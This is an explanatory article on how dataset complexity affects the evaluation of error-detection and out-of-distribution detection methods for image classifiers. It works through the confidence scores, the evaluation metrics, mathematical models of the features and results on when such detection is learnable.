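# How dataset complexity affects the evaluation of error and out-of-distribution detection methods

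## What error and out-of-distribution detectors do and how they are scored

An image classifier assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list, even when the picture is blurry, two classes fit equally well, or the object belongs to no class on the list. A rejection method withholds the classifier's predictions when they look unreliable, so that a person or a fallback system can take over.

Rejection methods serve two tasks. Error detection ranks a classifier's predictions to separate correct ones from incorrect ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data and usually belong to classes absent from it. Inputs from the same source and classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Researchers developed most methods for both tasks on small datasets of tiny images, mainly handwritten digits and photographs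 of ten kinds of object. Applications often involve hundreds of similar classes, large images, and unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. A method that ranks first on the small datasets may not rank first in these applications.

### From raw outputs to a decision

The classifiers in this field are neural networks. For an input x the network computes its features, the numbers in its last hidden layer, and from the features one raw output per class, the logit. Write zₖ for the logit of class k. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

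pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network predicts the class with the largest pₖ. For example, a network with three classes, cat, dog and ship, might produce the logits 5, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 152.1, so the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 148.4/152.1, or 97.6%.

A reject option also needs a confidence score and a threshold. If an input's score reaches the threshold, the system returns the prediction; otherwise it abstains. With a higher threshold, the system returns fewer wrong predictions but also fewer predictions overall. Because the system only compares the score with the threshold, the score doesn't need to be an accurate probability, as long as it ranks trustworthy inputs above untrustworthy ones.

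*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021), a survey of a literature that goes back to 1970, distinguishes two kinds of abstention, ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. An ambiguous input lies where known classes overlap, or where the classifier has learned the boundary between them badly. For example, a small blurred photograph might show a cat or a dog. More training data does not always help, because the picture may lack the detail needed to tell them apart. A novel input is unlike anything in the training data. The cat-dog-ship network has no correct answer available for a photograph of a zebra, however sharp the picture. Novelty can also come from a broken sensor or from slow changes in the world after training.

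Error detection deals mostly with ambiguity and OOD detection with novelty, but this division isn't exact, because a classifier can also be confidently wrong about a clear picture of a known class. What a rejector can detect also depends on its design. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a rejector that filters inputs before they reach the classifier is normally used only to detect novelty, because it has no information about where the classifier goes wrong.

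OOD detection also requires deciding which kinds of novelty count. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish semantic shift, in which the classes change, from covariate shift, in which the appearance changes but the class stays the same. A pencil sketch of a cat would be a covariate shift for a network trained on photographs. OOD detection chiefly targets semantic shift, where the network should make no prediction, whereas under covariate shift a correct prediction is usually preferable.

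### Scores computed from a trained classifier

Post-hoc detectors compute their score from an already trained classifier, without retraining it. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class:

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call the same quantity "softmax response" and describe it as old folklore among neural network researchers. MaxLogit skips the softmax and uses the largest logit as it stands:

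MaxLogit(x) = maxₖ zₖ

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the maximum logit as the detection score for data with many classes. In such data, similar classes can split the probability among themselves, which lowers the maximum softmax probability (MSP) even for an in-distribution image.

The two scores differ because the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to each logit in the cat example gives 15, 11 and 10, which leaves MSP at 97.6% but raises MaxLogit from 5 to 15. If familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits overall, only MaxLogit retains that information.

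Energy, a score from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, draws on all the logits together:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

(The general formula has an adjustable temperature, here set to 1.) Low energy goes with familiar inputs, so detectors use −E(x) as the confidence score. For the logits 5, 1 and 0 it equals log 152.1, or 5.02, barely above the largest logit, since the largest term dominates the sum. A line of algebra ties the three scores together:

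log MSP(x) = MaxLogit(x) + E(x)

For ID inputs the first term on the right tends to be high and the second low, so they partly cancel in the MSP. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The MSPs were nearly equal, at 1.0 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the values of −E were 11.19 and 7.11. This single chosen pair illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often using −E helps.

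The Mahalanobis score uses the features instead of the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the features of each class's training images to get a class mean μₖ, and compute a single covariance matrix S, common to all classes, for the spread of the features around those means. With h(x) for the features of x, the score is

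M(x) = maxₖ −(h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

This score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, so higher again means more familiar. The factor S⁻¹ gives deviations less weight in directions where the training features vary more. The formula assumes that the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by showing that such distributions would lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove that real features satisfy it.

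ODIN (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017, *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*) still uses the maximum softmax probability as its score, but it divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax and adds a small perturbation to each input to raise its score. The perturbation tends to raise the scores of in-distribution inputs more than those of out-of-distribution inputs.

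### The metrics, worked out on ten inputs

Suppose a classifier receives ten inputs, six of them ID and four OOD, and a detector assigns them these invented confidence scores.

| Input | Confidence | Origin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | ID | right |
| B | 0.97 | ID | right |
| C | 0.95 | OOD | no right answer exists |
| D | 0.92 | ID | right |
| E | 0.88 | ID | wrong |
| F | 0.81 | ID | right |
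| G | 0.74 | OOD | no right answer exists |
| H | 0.66 | ID | wrong |
| I | 0.52 | OOD | no right answer exists |
| J | 0.40 | OOD | no right answer exists |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positive cases accepted against the share of negative cases accepted as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so it can be computed by counting pairs. With ID inputs as positives, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. Two ID inputs score above C, five above G, and all six above both I and J. So 2 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 19 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 19/24, or 79%. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

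AUROC also measures error detection, with correct predictions as positives and wrong ones as negatives, excluding OOD inputs. Three of the four correct predictions score above E and all four score above H, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%, which differs from the AUROC that the same scores give for OOD detection.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Accepting five of the six ID inputs here would reach only 83%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.66 to accept all six. At that threshold the detector also accepts two of the four OOD inputs, C and G, so FPR95 is 50%. FPR95 depends on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores. If H had scored 0.45, the detector would also have accepted input I and FPR95 would have risen to 75%, while AUROC would have fallen only from 79% to 75%.

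Error detection can also be scored with the risk-coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold past the six ID inputs one at a time traces the curve.

| Accepted inputs | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
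|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 0 | 0% |
| A, B | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| A, B, D | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| A, B, D, E | 67% | 1 | 25% |
| A, B, D, E, F | 83% | 1 | 20% |
| A, B, D, E, F, H | 100% | 2 | 33% |

A user who can tolerate no errors gets answers on half of the ID inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv apply the same analysis to real classifiers. With MSP as the score, their CIFAR-10 network could hold its error rate to 1% while answering on more than 78% of images. Adding the four OOD inputs, and counting each one the system accepts as a failure, raises the risk. The most confident half of all ten inputs, A to E, then contains two failures, a risk of 40%, compared with zero for the most confident half of the ID inputs alone.

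AURC, the area under this curve, condenses it to one number. Averaging the six selective risks in the table gives 13.1%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. It proposes AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number of accepted inputs. In the example, the six values become 0, 0, 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6, which average 11.1%. Lower values are better for both measures.

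Results can look quite different from one metric to another. Liu and colleagues compared MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD datasets. Switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, energy had the better FPR95, but MSP had the better AUROC.

A detector's reported performance depends on which version of the method was run, as well as on the metric. The full Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues perturbs the input and combines features from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, it reached an AUROC of 99.1%, compared with 93.9% for M(x) alone and 89.9% for MSP. Comparing "Mahalanobis" figures from two papers therefore requires checking which version each one used.

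### What "dataset complexity" can mean

Researchers use the word "complexity" for several different things. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023), a complex dataset has many classes and therefore more ambiguous examples, and the simplified versions keep only two classes each. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the word for the content of the OOD images, which range from plain single-colour pictures (least complex) to pictures with busy backgrounds and several objects (most complex). In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), complexity increases as the OOD data get closer to the ID data and as the number of classes and data sources grows. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) measures each image's complexity by the size of its compressed PNG file.

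These measures may disagree. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) contains photographs of small objects, such as grains and nuts, taken against a uniform blue background in an industrial sorting machine. A photograph of a single wheat grain should compress very well, but one of the paper's tasks is to distinguish 12 types of wheat, some of which only an expert can tell apart.

Dataset complexity is safer to describe one property at a time: the number of classes, the similarity between classes, the size and variety of the images, the rate of wrong labels, the amount of training data per class, and how close the OOD inputs are to the ID inputs. Five image sets common in this literature differ in several of these properties at once.

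| Dataset | Classes | Image size in pixels | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 28 × 28, greyscale | about 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 500 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 500 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | varied, often resized to 256 × 256 | about 1,200 on average |

The CIFAR figures come from *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, a web page by Krizhevsky, one of the dataset's creators. The TinyImageNet figures come from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. ImageNet-1k is the dataset for a yearly visual recognition contest. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) reports that it has more than 1.2 million training images, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) counts 1,431,167 images in the whole 2012 edition.

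Researchers who want harder data most often move from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which changes three things at once. There are ten times as many classes, each class has a tenth as many training images, and the classes are more similar to each other. CIFAR-10 excludes pickup trucks from both its automobile and truck classes to keep the two distinct, as Krizhevsky explains, whereas CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of related classes, such as beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale, or maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. Image size stays the same. Moving to ImageNet-1k changes image size too, and partly reverses the shortage of training images per class. If a detector does worse after either move, researchers cannot tell from the drop alone which property caused it.

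Label noise is harder to find in a table, because a dataset's creators seldom know how many of its labels are wrong. The collection of 80 million tiny images from which CIFAR's creators took their images is an extreme case. Nobody verified the collection by hand, and Russakovsky and colleagues consider it less suitable for evaluation because of its many errors.

Closeness is a property of a pair of datasets, the ID dataset and the OOD dataset used to test the detector. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it at all. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) follows a scheme in which CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are near-OOD for CIFAR-10, and MNIST, house numbers, textures and scenes are far-OOD. When MNIST is the ID dataset, printed letters and pictures of clothing count as near-OOD. The same dataset can therefore be easy to detect in one pair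 and hard to detect in another. Liang and colleagues measured closeness as a statistical distance between sets of images, and their detector tended to do worse as the distance shrank.

### How the two tasks came together

Classifiers that abstain were studied long before deep learning, but little of that work concerned neural networks. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) considered two tasks together. The first is to predict whether a trained classifier will get a given test example wrong, and the second is to predict whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a deliberately simple baseline for both tasks and invited others to improve on it.

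Their vision experiments used a small three-layer network on MNIST and a wide residual network, a much deeper design, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In error detection, MSP reached an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, while the classifiers' error rates rose from 1.7% to 5.0% to 20.7%. Wrong predictions on MNIST still had an average MSP of 86%, so MSP was a poor estimate of the chance of being right, even though it ranked the predictions well.

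In the OOD detection tests, MSP reached an AUROC of 95% with the CIFAR-10 network and 91% with the CIFAR-100 network when the OOD images came from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene. The gap was wider with random Gaussian noise, at 97% to 88%. The lowest AUROC in vision was 85%, for the simplest ID data, MNIST, against notMNIST, a set of typeface characters. MNIST reached 96% against handwritten characters from Omniglot and 99% against uniform noise. The number of ID classes alone therefore did not determine how hard an ID-OOD pair was.

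Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested detection on text and speech. It worked poorly in one test, where they trained a network to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and then gave it tweets and weblogs. The AUROC was 80% for tweets and only 61% for weblogs, which they described as unusually close to the training data. They advised later researchers to try a variety of tasks and not to tie their evaluations to the datasets in the paper.

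In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues complained that research on OOD detection still relied mainly on low-resolution images and few classes. By then, there were signs that the good results might not hold in other settings. When Liang and colleagues reran MSP with a different network (DenseNet) and used shrunken TinyImageNet images as OOD data, its AUROC was 94.1% for CIFAR-10 and 70.4% for CIFAR-100. This gap of 23.7 points was far larger than the four-point gap in the SUN test.

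Error detectors that perform almost equally well on small datasets can differ widely on a large one. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared MSP with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and treats variation in the output as uncertainty. On both CIFAR datasets, the two methods had nearly identical risk-coverage curves. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with MSP and more than 20% with dropout.

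Krumpl and colleagues report that ImageNet-1k has since become the default ID dataset, but *Representation Trajectories Matters* still included MNIST and the CIFAR sets among its ID benchmarks in July 2026. The original experiments did not show whether high scores on digits and small images, and the method rankings based on them, carry over to data with more classes, more similar classes, larger images and less obvious novel inputs.

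## What mathematical models predict about harder data

A mathematical model lets researchers vary one property of the data and hold the rest fixed, whereas moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet changes several at once. However, the model's assumptions about logits or features may not hold for a real network.

### Look-alike classes and the softmax

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MaxLogit because a classifier can split probability among similar-looking classes, which lowers the MSP of a familiar image. A detector that treats low MSP as a sign of novelty then rejects the image, even though only its exact class is uncertain. They expect this problem to be worse on ImageNet-1k, where many classes look alike, than on CIFAR-10, whose classes look quite different from one another.

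Large datasets have more classes, and those classes are more similar. An invented example can separate the effects of these two differences. Suppose one ID image fits two similar classes equally well, so two of its logits are 10 and the rest are 0. A second ID image clearly belongs to one class, with one logit of 10 and the rest 0. An OOD image weakly resembles one class, with one logit of 5 and the rest 0.

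| Number of classes | MSP, ID image with two look-alike classes | MSP, ID image with one clear class | MSP, OOD image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

With ten classes, the ambiguous ID image gets a maximum softmax probability of exp(10) / (2 exp(10) + 8), or 0.50, and the OOD image gets exp(5) / (exp(5) + 9), or 0.94. The detector therefore ranks the OOD image as more likely to be ID. With 1,000 classes, it ranks the two images correctly, because every zero logit adds 1 to the softmax's denominator. The sum of these additions is small compared with exp(10), about 22,000, but large compared with exp(5), about 148. The ranking becomes correct at about 150 classes.

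In this example, similarity between classes makes detection worse, and adding classes reverses the effect. The ID image with one clear class ranks above the OOD image in both rows. More generally, when m classes tie as the most plausible, the MSP is at most 1/m, however many other classes there are.

The example keeps the logits fixed as the number of classes grows, but a network trained on 1,000 classes would learn different logits. An OOD image can also resemble several classes, which lowers its MSP in the same way, so dispersal hurts detection only if it affects ID images more. When *MOS* (2021) expanded the training data from 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, MSP's FPR95 rose from 17% to 77%, but larger subsets of ImageNet can also contain more look-alikes.

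Dispersal does not necessarily hurt error detection. If two classes are equally likely, the classifier has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong one, and an MSP of 0.50 correctly reflects that risk. In OOD detection, the same low score is a mistake because it suggests that an in-distribution input is OOD. Harder data could therefore affect the two tasks quite differently.

### Does the largest logit escape the problem?

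MaxLogit ranks the example correctly in every case, scoring both ID images 10 and the OOD image 5. But its score is a maximum over all the classes, so it tends to grow with the number of classes. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that logits, being unnormalised, "are not affected by the number of classes", which is true in the narrow sense that adding a class with a low logit doesn't change the largest one.

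Suppose the logits of an OOD image are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest logit then averages about 1.5 with 10 classes, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Suppose also that the logits of an ID image are drawn the same way, except that 4 is added to the logit of the correct class. Using the largest logit to separate ID from OOD images then gives an AUROC of about 98% with 10 classes and 85% with 1,000. This drop comes entirely from the number of classes, because no two classes in the model are similar.

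Real logits are correlated. An image that raises the logit for one breed of dog will usually raise the logits for other breeds, so 1,000 classes probably offer far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a high value. Hendrycks and colleagues found that MaxLogit improved AUROC over MSP by 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 10 on the scene dataset Places365. These gains are consistent with harder data degrading MaxLogit less than MSP, though it could still degrade both.

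### A Gaussian model of the features

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, built a fuller model, in which distance, dimension and the number of classes can each vary separately. They keep the Gaussian assumption behind the Mahalanobis score and add that all k classes are equally frequent. Write d(x, μᵢ) for the Mahalanobis distance from an input x to the mean μᵢ of class i. The density of ID data at x is then proportional to

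ES(x) = Σᵢ exp(−½ d(x, μᵢ)²)

Morteza and Li define the ideal detector as one that accepts an input when this density is high enough. Their score, GEM, is the logarithm of ES(x), so under the model's assumptions it matches the ideal detector exactly.

The paper's one-dimensional example shows that MSP does not track the density of ID data. The example has two classes with means −2 and 2 and variance 1. ES is 0.27 at x = 0, halfway between the means, and 0.14 at x = 4, so ID data are twice as dense at the midpoint. Yet MSP is only 0.5 at the midpoint and almost 1 at x = 4, and it stays near 1 as x increases further. This is the dispersal problem again, but it also shows a second fault, which is that MSP is highest where training data almost never occur.

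The Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest class, while GEM sums over all classes. Halving the Mahalanobis score puts both on the same scale, and they then differ by at most log k, which is 2.3 for 10 classes and 6.9 for 1,000. Morteza and Li found the two almost indistinguishable on real networks. Averaged over six OOD datasets, both had an FPR95 of 37% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 57% with CIFAR-100. Energy computed from the logits did better on CIFAR-10, at 33%, but much worse on CIFAR-100, at 74%. So a score that is ideal under the Gaussian model can do worse than one that isn't, even on a small dataset.

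To study difficulty, Morteza and Li add an assumption about the OOD data, which they also take to be Gaussian, with the same covariance and a mean μ_out. They measure separation by

D = (average of ES over ID inputs) − (average of ES over OOD inputs)

Their Theorem 1 gives two bounds. With αᵢ for half the Mahalanobis distance between μᵢ and μ_out,

average of ES over OOD inputs ≤ Σᵢ [P(d(x, μ_out) ≥ αᵢ) + exp(−½ αᵢ²)]

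D ≤ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first bound follows from splitting the OOD inputs into two groups. Some are at least αᵢ from the OOD mean μ_out, and each of these adds at most 1 to the average. The others are closer to μ_out, so by the triangle inequality they are at least αᵢ from class i and add at most exp(−½ αᵢ²). The bound goes to zero as the OOD mean moves far away from every class. The second bound shows that D must also go to zero as the OOD mean approaches the class means. Detection should therefore be easy for far-OOD inputs and hard for near-OOD inputs.

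Morteza and Li's Corollary 1 restates the first bound using the full distance instead of half of it, which makes the bound too strong. With one class, one dimension and a distance of 4, the average is 0.013, but the corollary gives an upper limit of 0.0004. The conclusion about very large distances still holds. At realistic dimensions, however, even the correct bound rules out almost nothing. In 512 dimensions, an input typically lies about 23 units from its own mean. If the class means are 10 units from μ_out, the bound limits each class's average contribution to about 1, which is already the maximum possible.

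Proposition 2 deals with the number of classes. It places every class mean at the same distance r from the OOD mean, in directions at right angles to one another, so that any two classes are √2·r apart. The covariance is the identity matrix. Let A(γ) be the average of exp(−½‖x − ν‖²) when x comes from a Gaussian whose mean lies at distance γ from ν. An ID input gets A(0) on average from its own class and A(√2·r) from each of the k − 1 others. An OOD input gets A(r) from each of the k classes. Subtracting gives

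D = A(0) − A(r) + (k − 1)(A(√2·r) − A(r))

A falls with distance, so the last bracket is negative and D shrinks as k grows. Morteza and Li conclude that their detector gets worse with more classes.

These predictions were tested on 20,000 simulated ID inputs, with results averaged over five runs. FPR95 fell as the distance r increased. At the same distance, it was higher with 100 classes than with 10, but this gap closed at very large distances. With r fixed at 10, FPR95 rose as the dimension increased from 100 to 1,000. It also rose as the number of classes increased from 10 to 100 in 512 dimensions.

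### What causes the decline in the simulations

The simulations agree with Proposition 2 about the direction of the class effect, but the proposition can't explain its size. For Gaussian data A has a closed form, A(γ) = 2^(−d/2) exp(−γ²/4), where d is now the number of dimensions. Substituting it gives

D = 2^(−d/2) [1 − exp(−r²/4) + (k − 1)(exp(−r²/2) − exp(−r²/4))]

At r = 10, exp(−r²/4) is about 10⁻¹¹. Going from 10 to 100 classes therefore lowers D by about one part in a billion, which is far too little to visibly raise FPR95.

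D is also a poor stand-in for an error rate such as FPR95, because D is a difference between averages of an unnormalised score, while FPR95 depends only on how the scores are ordered. In 512 dimensions, a typical ID input has an ES of about 10⁻¹¹¹, but the average over ID inputs is about 10⁻⁷⁷. Almost all of that average comes from inputs so rare that no sample of 20,000 would contain one.

Even the sign of the class term depends on where the OOD data lies relative to the classes. Morteza and Li place the OOD data nearer to each class than the classes are to each other. If the OOD mean is instead farther from the classes than they are from one another, the term becomes positive and D grows with k. Many fine-grained classes tested against far-OOD inputs would be closer to this second case.

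A better explanation of the simulated decline is that an OOD input has more chances to fall near some class. For an ID input, the logarithm of ES is close to −½‖ε‖², where ε is the random deviation from the class mean. In 512 dimensions this has a mean of −256 and a standard deviation of 16. For an OOD input at r = 10 it is approximately

−½‖ε‖² − 50 + 10 max(z₁, …, z_k)

where zᵢ is the component of ε in the direction of class i, a standard normal variable. The expected maximum is 1.5 for 10 classes and 2.5 for 100, so the average OOD score rises from about −291 to −281 while the ID average stays at −256. A normal approximation puts FPR95 at about 11% with a single class, 33% with 10 and 55% with 100. The mechanism is the one that raises MaxLogit for OOD images, and it works without any change in how similar the classes are.

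The same formula accounts for the effect of dimension. The term −50 + 10 max(z₁, …, z_k) separates ID from OOD inputs and doesn't depend on the dimension, but the standard deviation of −½‖ε‖² grows from 7 in 100 dimensions to 22 in 1,000. For ten classes, this raises FPR95 from under 1% to over 50%. Morteza and Li attribute the effect to OOD inputs lying farther from the origin in high dimensions, but ID inputs also lie farther from their own means. If the model describes features from a network's last hidden layer, the dimension is the number of those features, which the network's designer chooses, so larger images don't necessarily increase it.

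### When OOD detection is learnable

A different kind of theory concerns whether any algorithm could succeed, whatever score it used. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this using PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, the standard theory of when a learner's error approaches the lowest achievable error as its training data grow.

Here, a domain is an ID distribution paired with an OOD distribution. The learner must handle any domain in a given collection, but it sees only ID samples from the actual one. OOD detection is learnable over the collection if a single algorithm's expected risk approaches the best possible risk at a rate that holds for every domain in it. The risk counts both OOD inputs that the detector accepts and mistakes on ID inputs.

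Let α be the share of OOD inputs at test time, which the learner doesn't know. Fang and colleagues show that learnability then requires a linear condition:

lowest total risk = (1 − α) × lowest ID risk + α × lowest OOD risk

Suppose that 20% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs fall in the same region, where they cannot be distinguished, and that a perfect rule exists everywhere else. A rule that accepts everything in the region has a risk of 0.2α, and one that rejects everything there has a risk of 0.2(1 − α), so accepting is better only when α is below one half. At α = 0.5, the lowest total risk is 0.1. However, accepting every input reduces the ID risk alone to 0, and rejecting every input does the same for the OOD risk. The condition therefore fails, and the learner cannot determine which rule to use from any amount of ID data.

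OOD detection is therefore not learnable over the collection of all domains, for any set of rules that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. Fang and colleagues note that some near-OOD tasks may involve this kind of overlap and so may not be learnable either, but they leave a theory of near-OOD detection as an open question. Overlap here strictly means that the same input can come from either distribution. Two datasets with similar but distinct classes need not overlap, although blurred or badly labelled images can cause them to.

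Even when ID and OOD data never overlap, OOD detection can be unlearnable for models of limited capacity, including models that could learn ordinary classification. Fang and colleagues prove that detectors based on fully connected networks, including those that use MSP or energy, can learn the task over all non-overlapping domains only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The theorem also requires a sufficiently large network. Digital images meet the first condition only formally, since a 32 × 32 colour image with 256 levels per channel has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible values.

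The results are more favourable when the collection of distributions is narrower. Suppose it contains finitely many ID distributions and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, one rule can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk for every OOD distribution paired with that ID distribution. Far-OOD detection, where a fixed minimum distance separates ID and OOD data, is learnable with a suitable set of rules.

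Fang and colleagues prove that, with a single ID class, any overlap between ID and OOD data makes detection unlearnable for the kinds of network-based detectors they study. The proof requires the lowest possible ID risk to be zero. When several ID classes overlap one another, some classification errors are unavoidable, so the proof no longer applies. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection might be learnable in some such cases. The conjecture supports neither a general rule that more classes make detection harder nor one that they make it easier.

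In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though it is unaffected by α and so by the unknown OOD share. The obstacle here is that the learner doesn't know which OOD distribution it will face. Two possible distributions can overlap the ID data in different places, and the best ranking of inputs for one is then not the best for the other. Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect a universal detector and should design different ones for different settings.

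Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found this literature too pessimistic to explain why detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks. They let the learner take as many samples as are needed for a particular ID distribution, rather than requiring one sample size to suffice for every domain. Even under this weaker standard, a lack of overlap between ID and OOD data is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. But detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance τ separates ID from OOD data, or if the two don't overlap and either the ID or the OOD densities vary smoothly. If the ID data also occupy a region of limited size, a single sample size works for all domains.

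For data separated by τ, the procedure amounts to accepting every input within τ of a training example. An input that close to ID data can't be OOD, so the detector's only mistakes are rejecting ID inputs in regions the training data don't cover yet. The number of examples needed to cover these regions can grow exponentially with dimension. A line of length 10τ divides into 10 cells of width τ, a cube with sides of that length into 1,000, and a d-dimensional cube into 10^d. This count is a worst case, because real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. But it suggests why more varied ID data and closer OOD data would both require more training examples.

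Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties such as these. If so, a detector's success on a widely separated pair of datasets is weak evidence that it will succeed on a pair without that separation.

### Do the scores answer the right question?

The learnability results concern the best that any algorithm could do, whereas *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the scores that researchers use. MSP and the other logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which ID class to choose. Distance-based scores such as Mahalanobis measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. Neither type measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment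 to the scores will fix this.

In their clearest example, they trained a network on a very simple dataset of three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. When dogs were the OOD class, their features almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. A network trained on more animal classes would have had to learn such differences, so a larger and finer set of classes can also supply features that help OOD detection. This effect works against both dispersal and the growth of the maximum.

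To measure how much of the error comes from information missing from the features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of four networks trained on ImageNet-1k. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features to separate them. They call the gap between its AUROC and 100% "irreducible error", because no score computed from the features could recover information that the features lack. Even ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult near-OOD test set.

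"Irreducible" is somewhat too strong, because the oracle is linear and a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't. Earlier layers of the network might also retain details that the last hidden layer has lost. The figure is better read as an estimate of how much a simple detector could achieve if it were built with advance knowledge of what it had to detect.

Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions most useful for a particular OOD dataset, Mahalanobis improved by more than 10 points of AUROC on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs. There is no way to tell from ID data alone which directions will matter. This is a practical counterpart of Fang and colleagues' warning against universal detectors.

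Logit-based scores failed in both of the ways the argument predicts. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure about them even though they are ID. The scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. This case is close to the dispersal argument, except that the ambiguity comes from the content of a single picture rather than from classes that look alike. Networks were also as confident about OOD pictures of striped textures as about ID images. The average FPR95 of the logit-based scores across 14 networks was over 60%.

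Training on more data does not necessarily improve OOD detection. One common approach measures uncertainty about a model's parameters, which should in theory be high for unfamiliar inputs. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even though OOD inputs remain just as possible. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to three classes and found that its OOD detection got worse with more ID examples. Adding an "other" class worked only when the OOD examples in training resembled those at test time. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.

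Li and colleagues also reject density as the ideal, which challenges the starting point of Morteza and Li's model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on its likelihood under both the OOD and ID distributions. In their one-dimensional example, ID data have mean 0, OOD data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. Ranking inputs by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them by how far left they lie describes the ID data less accurately but gives 92.1%, because the OOD data tend to lie to the right.

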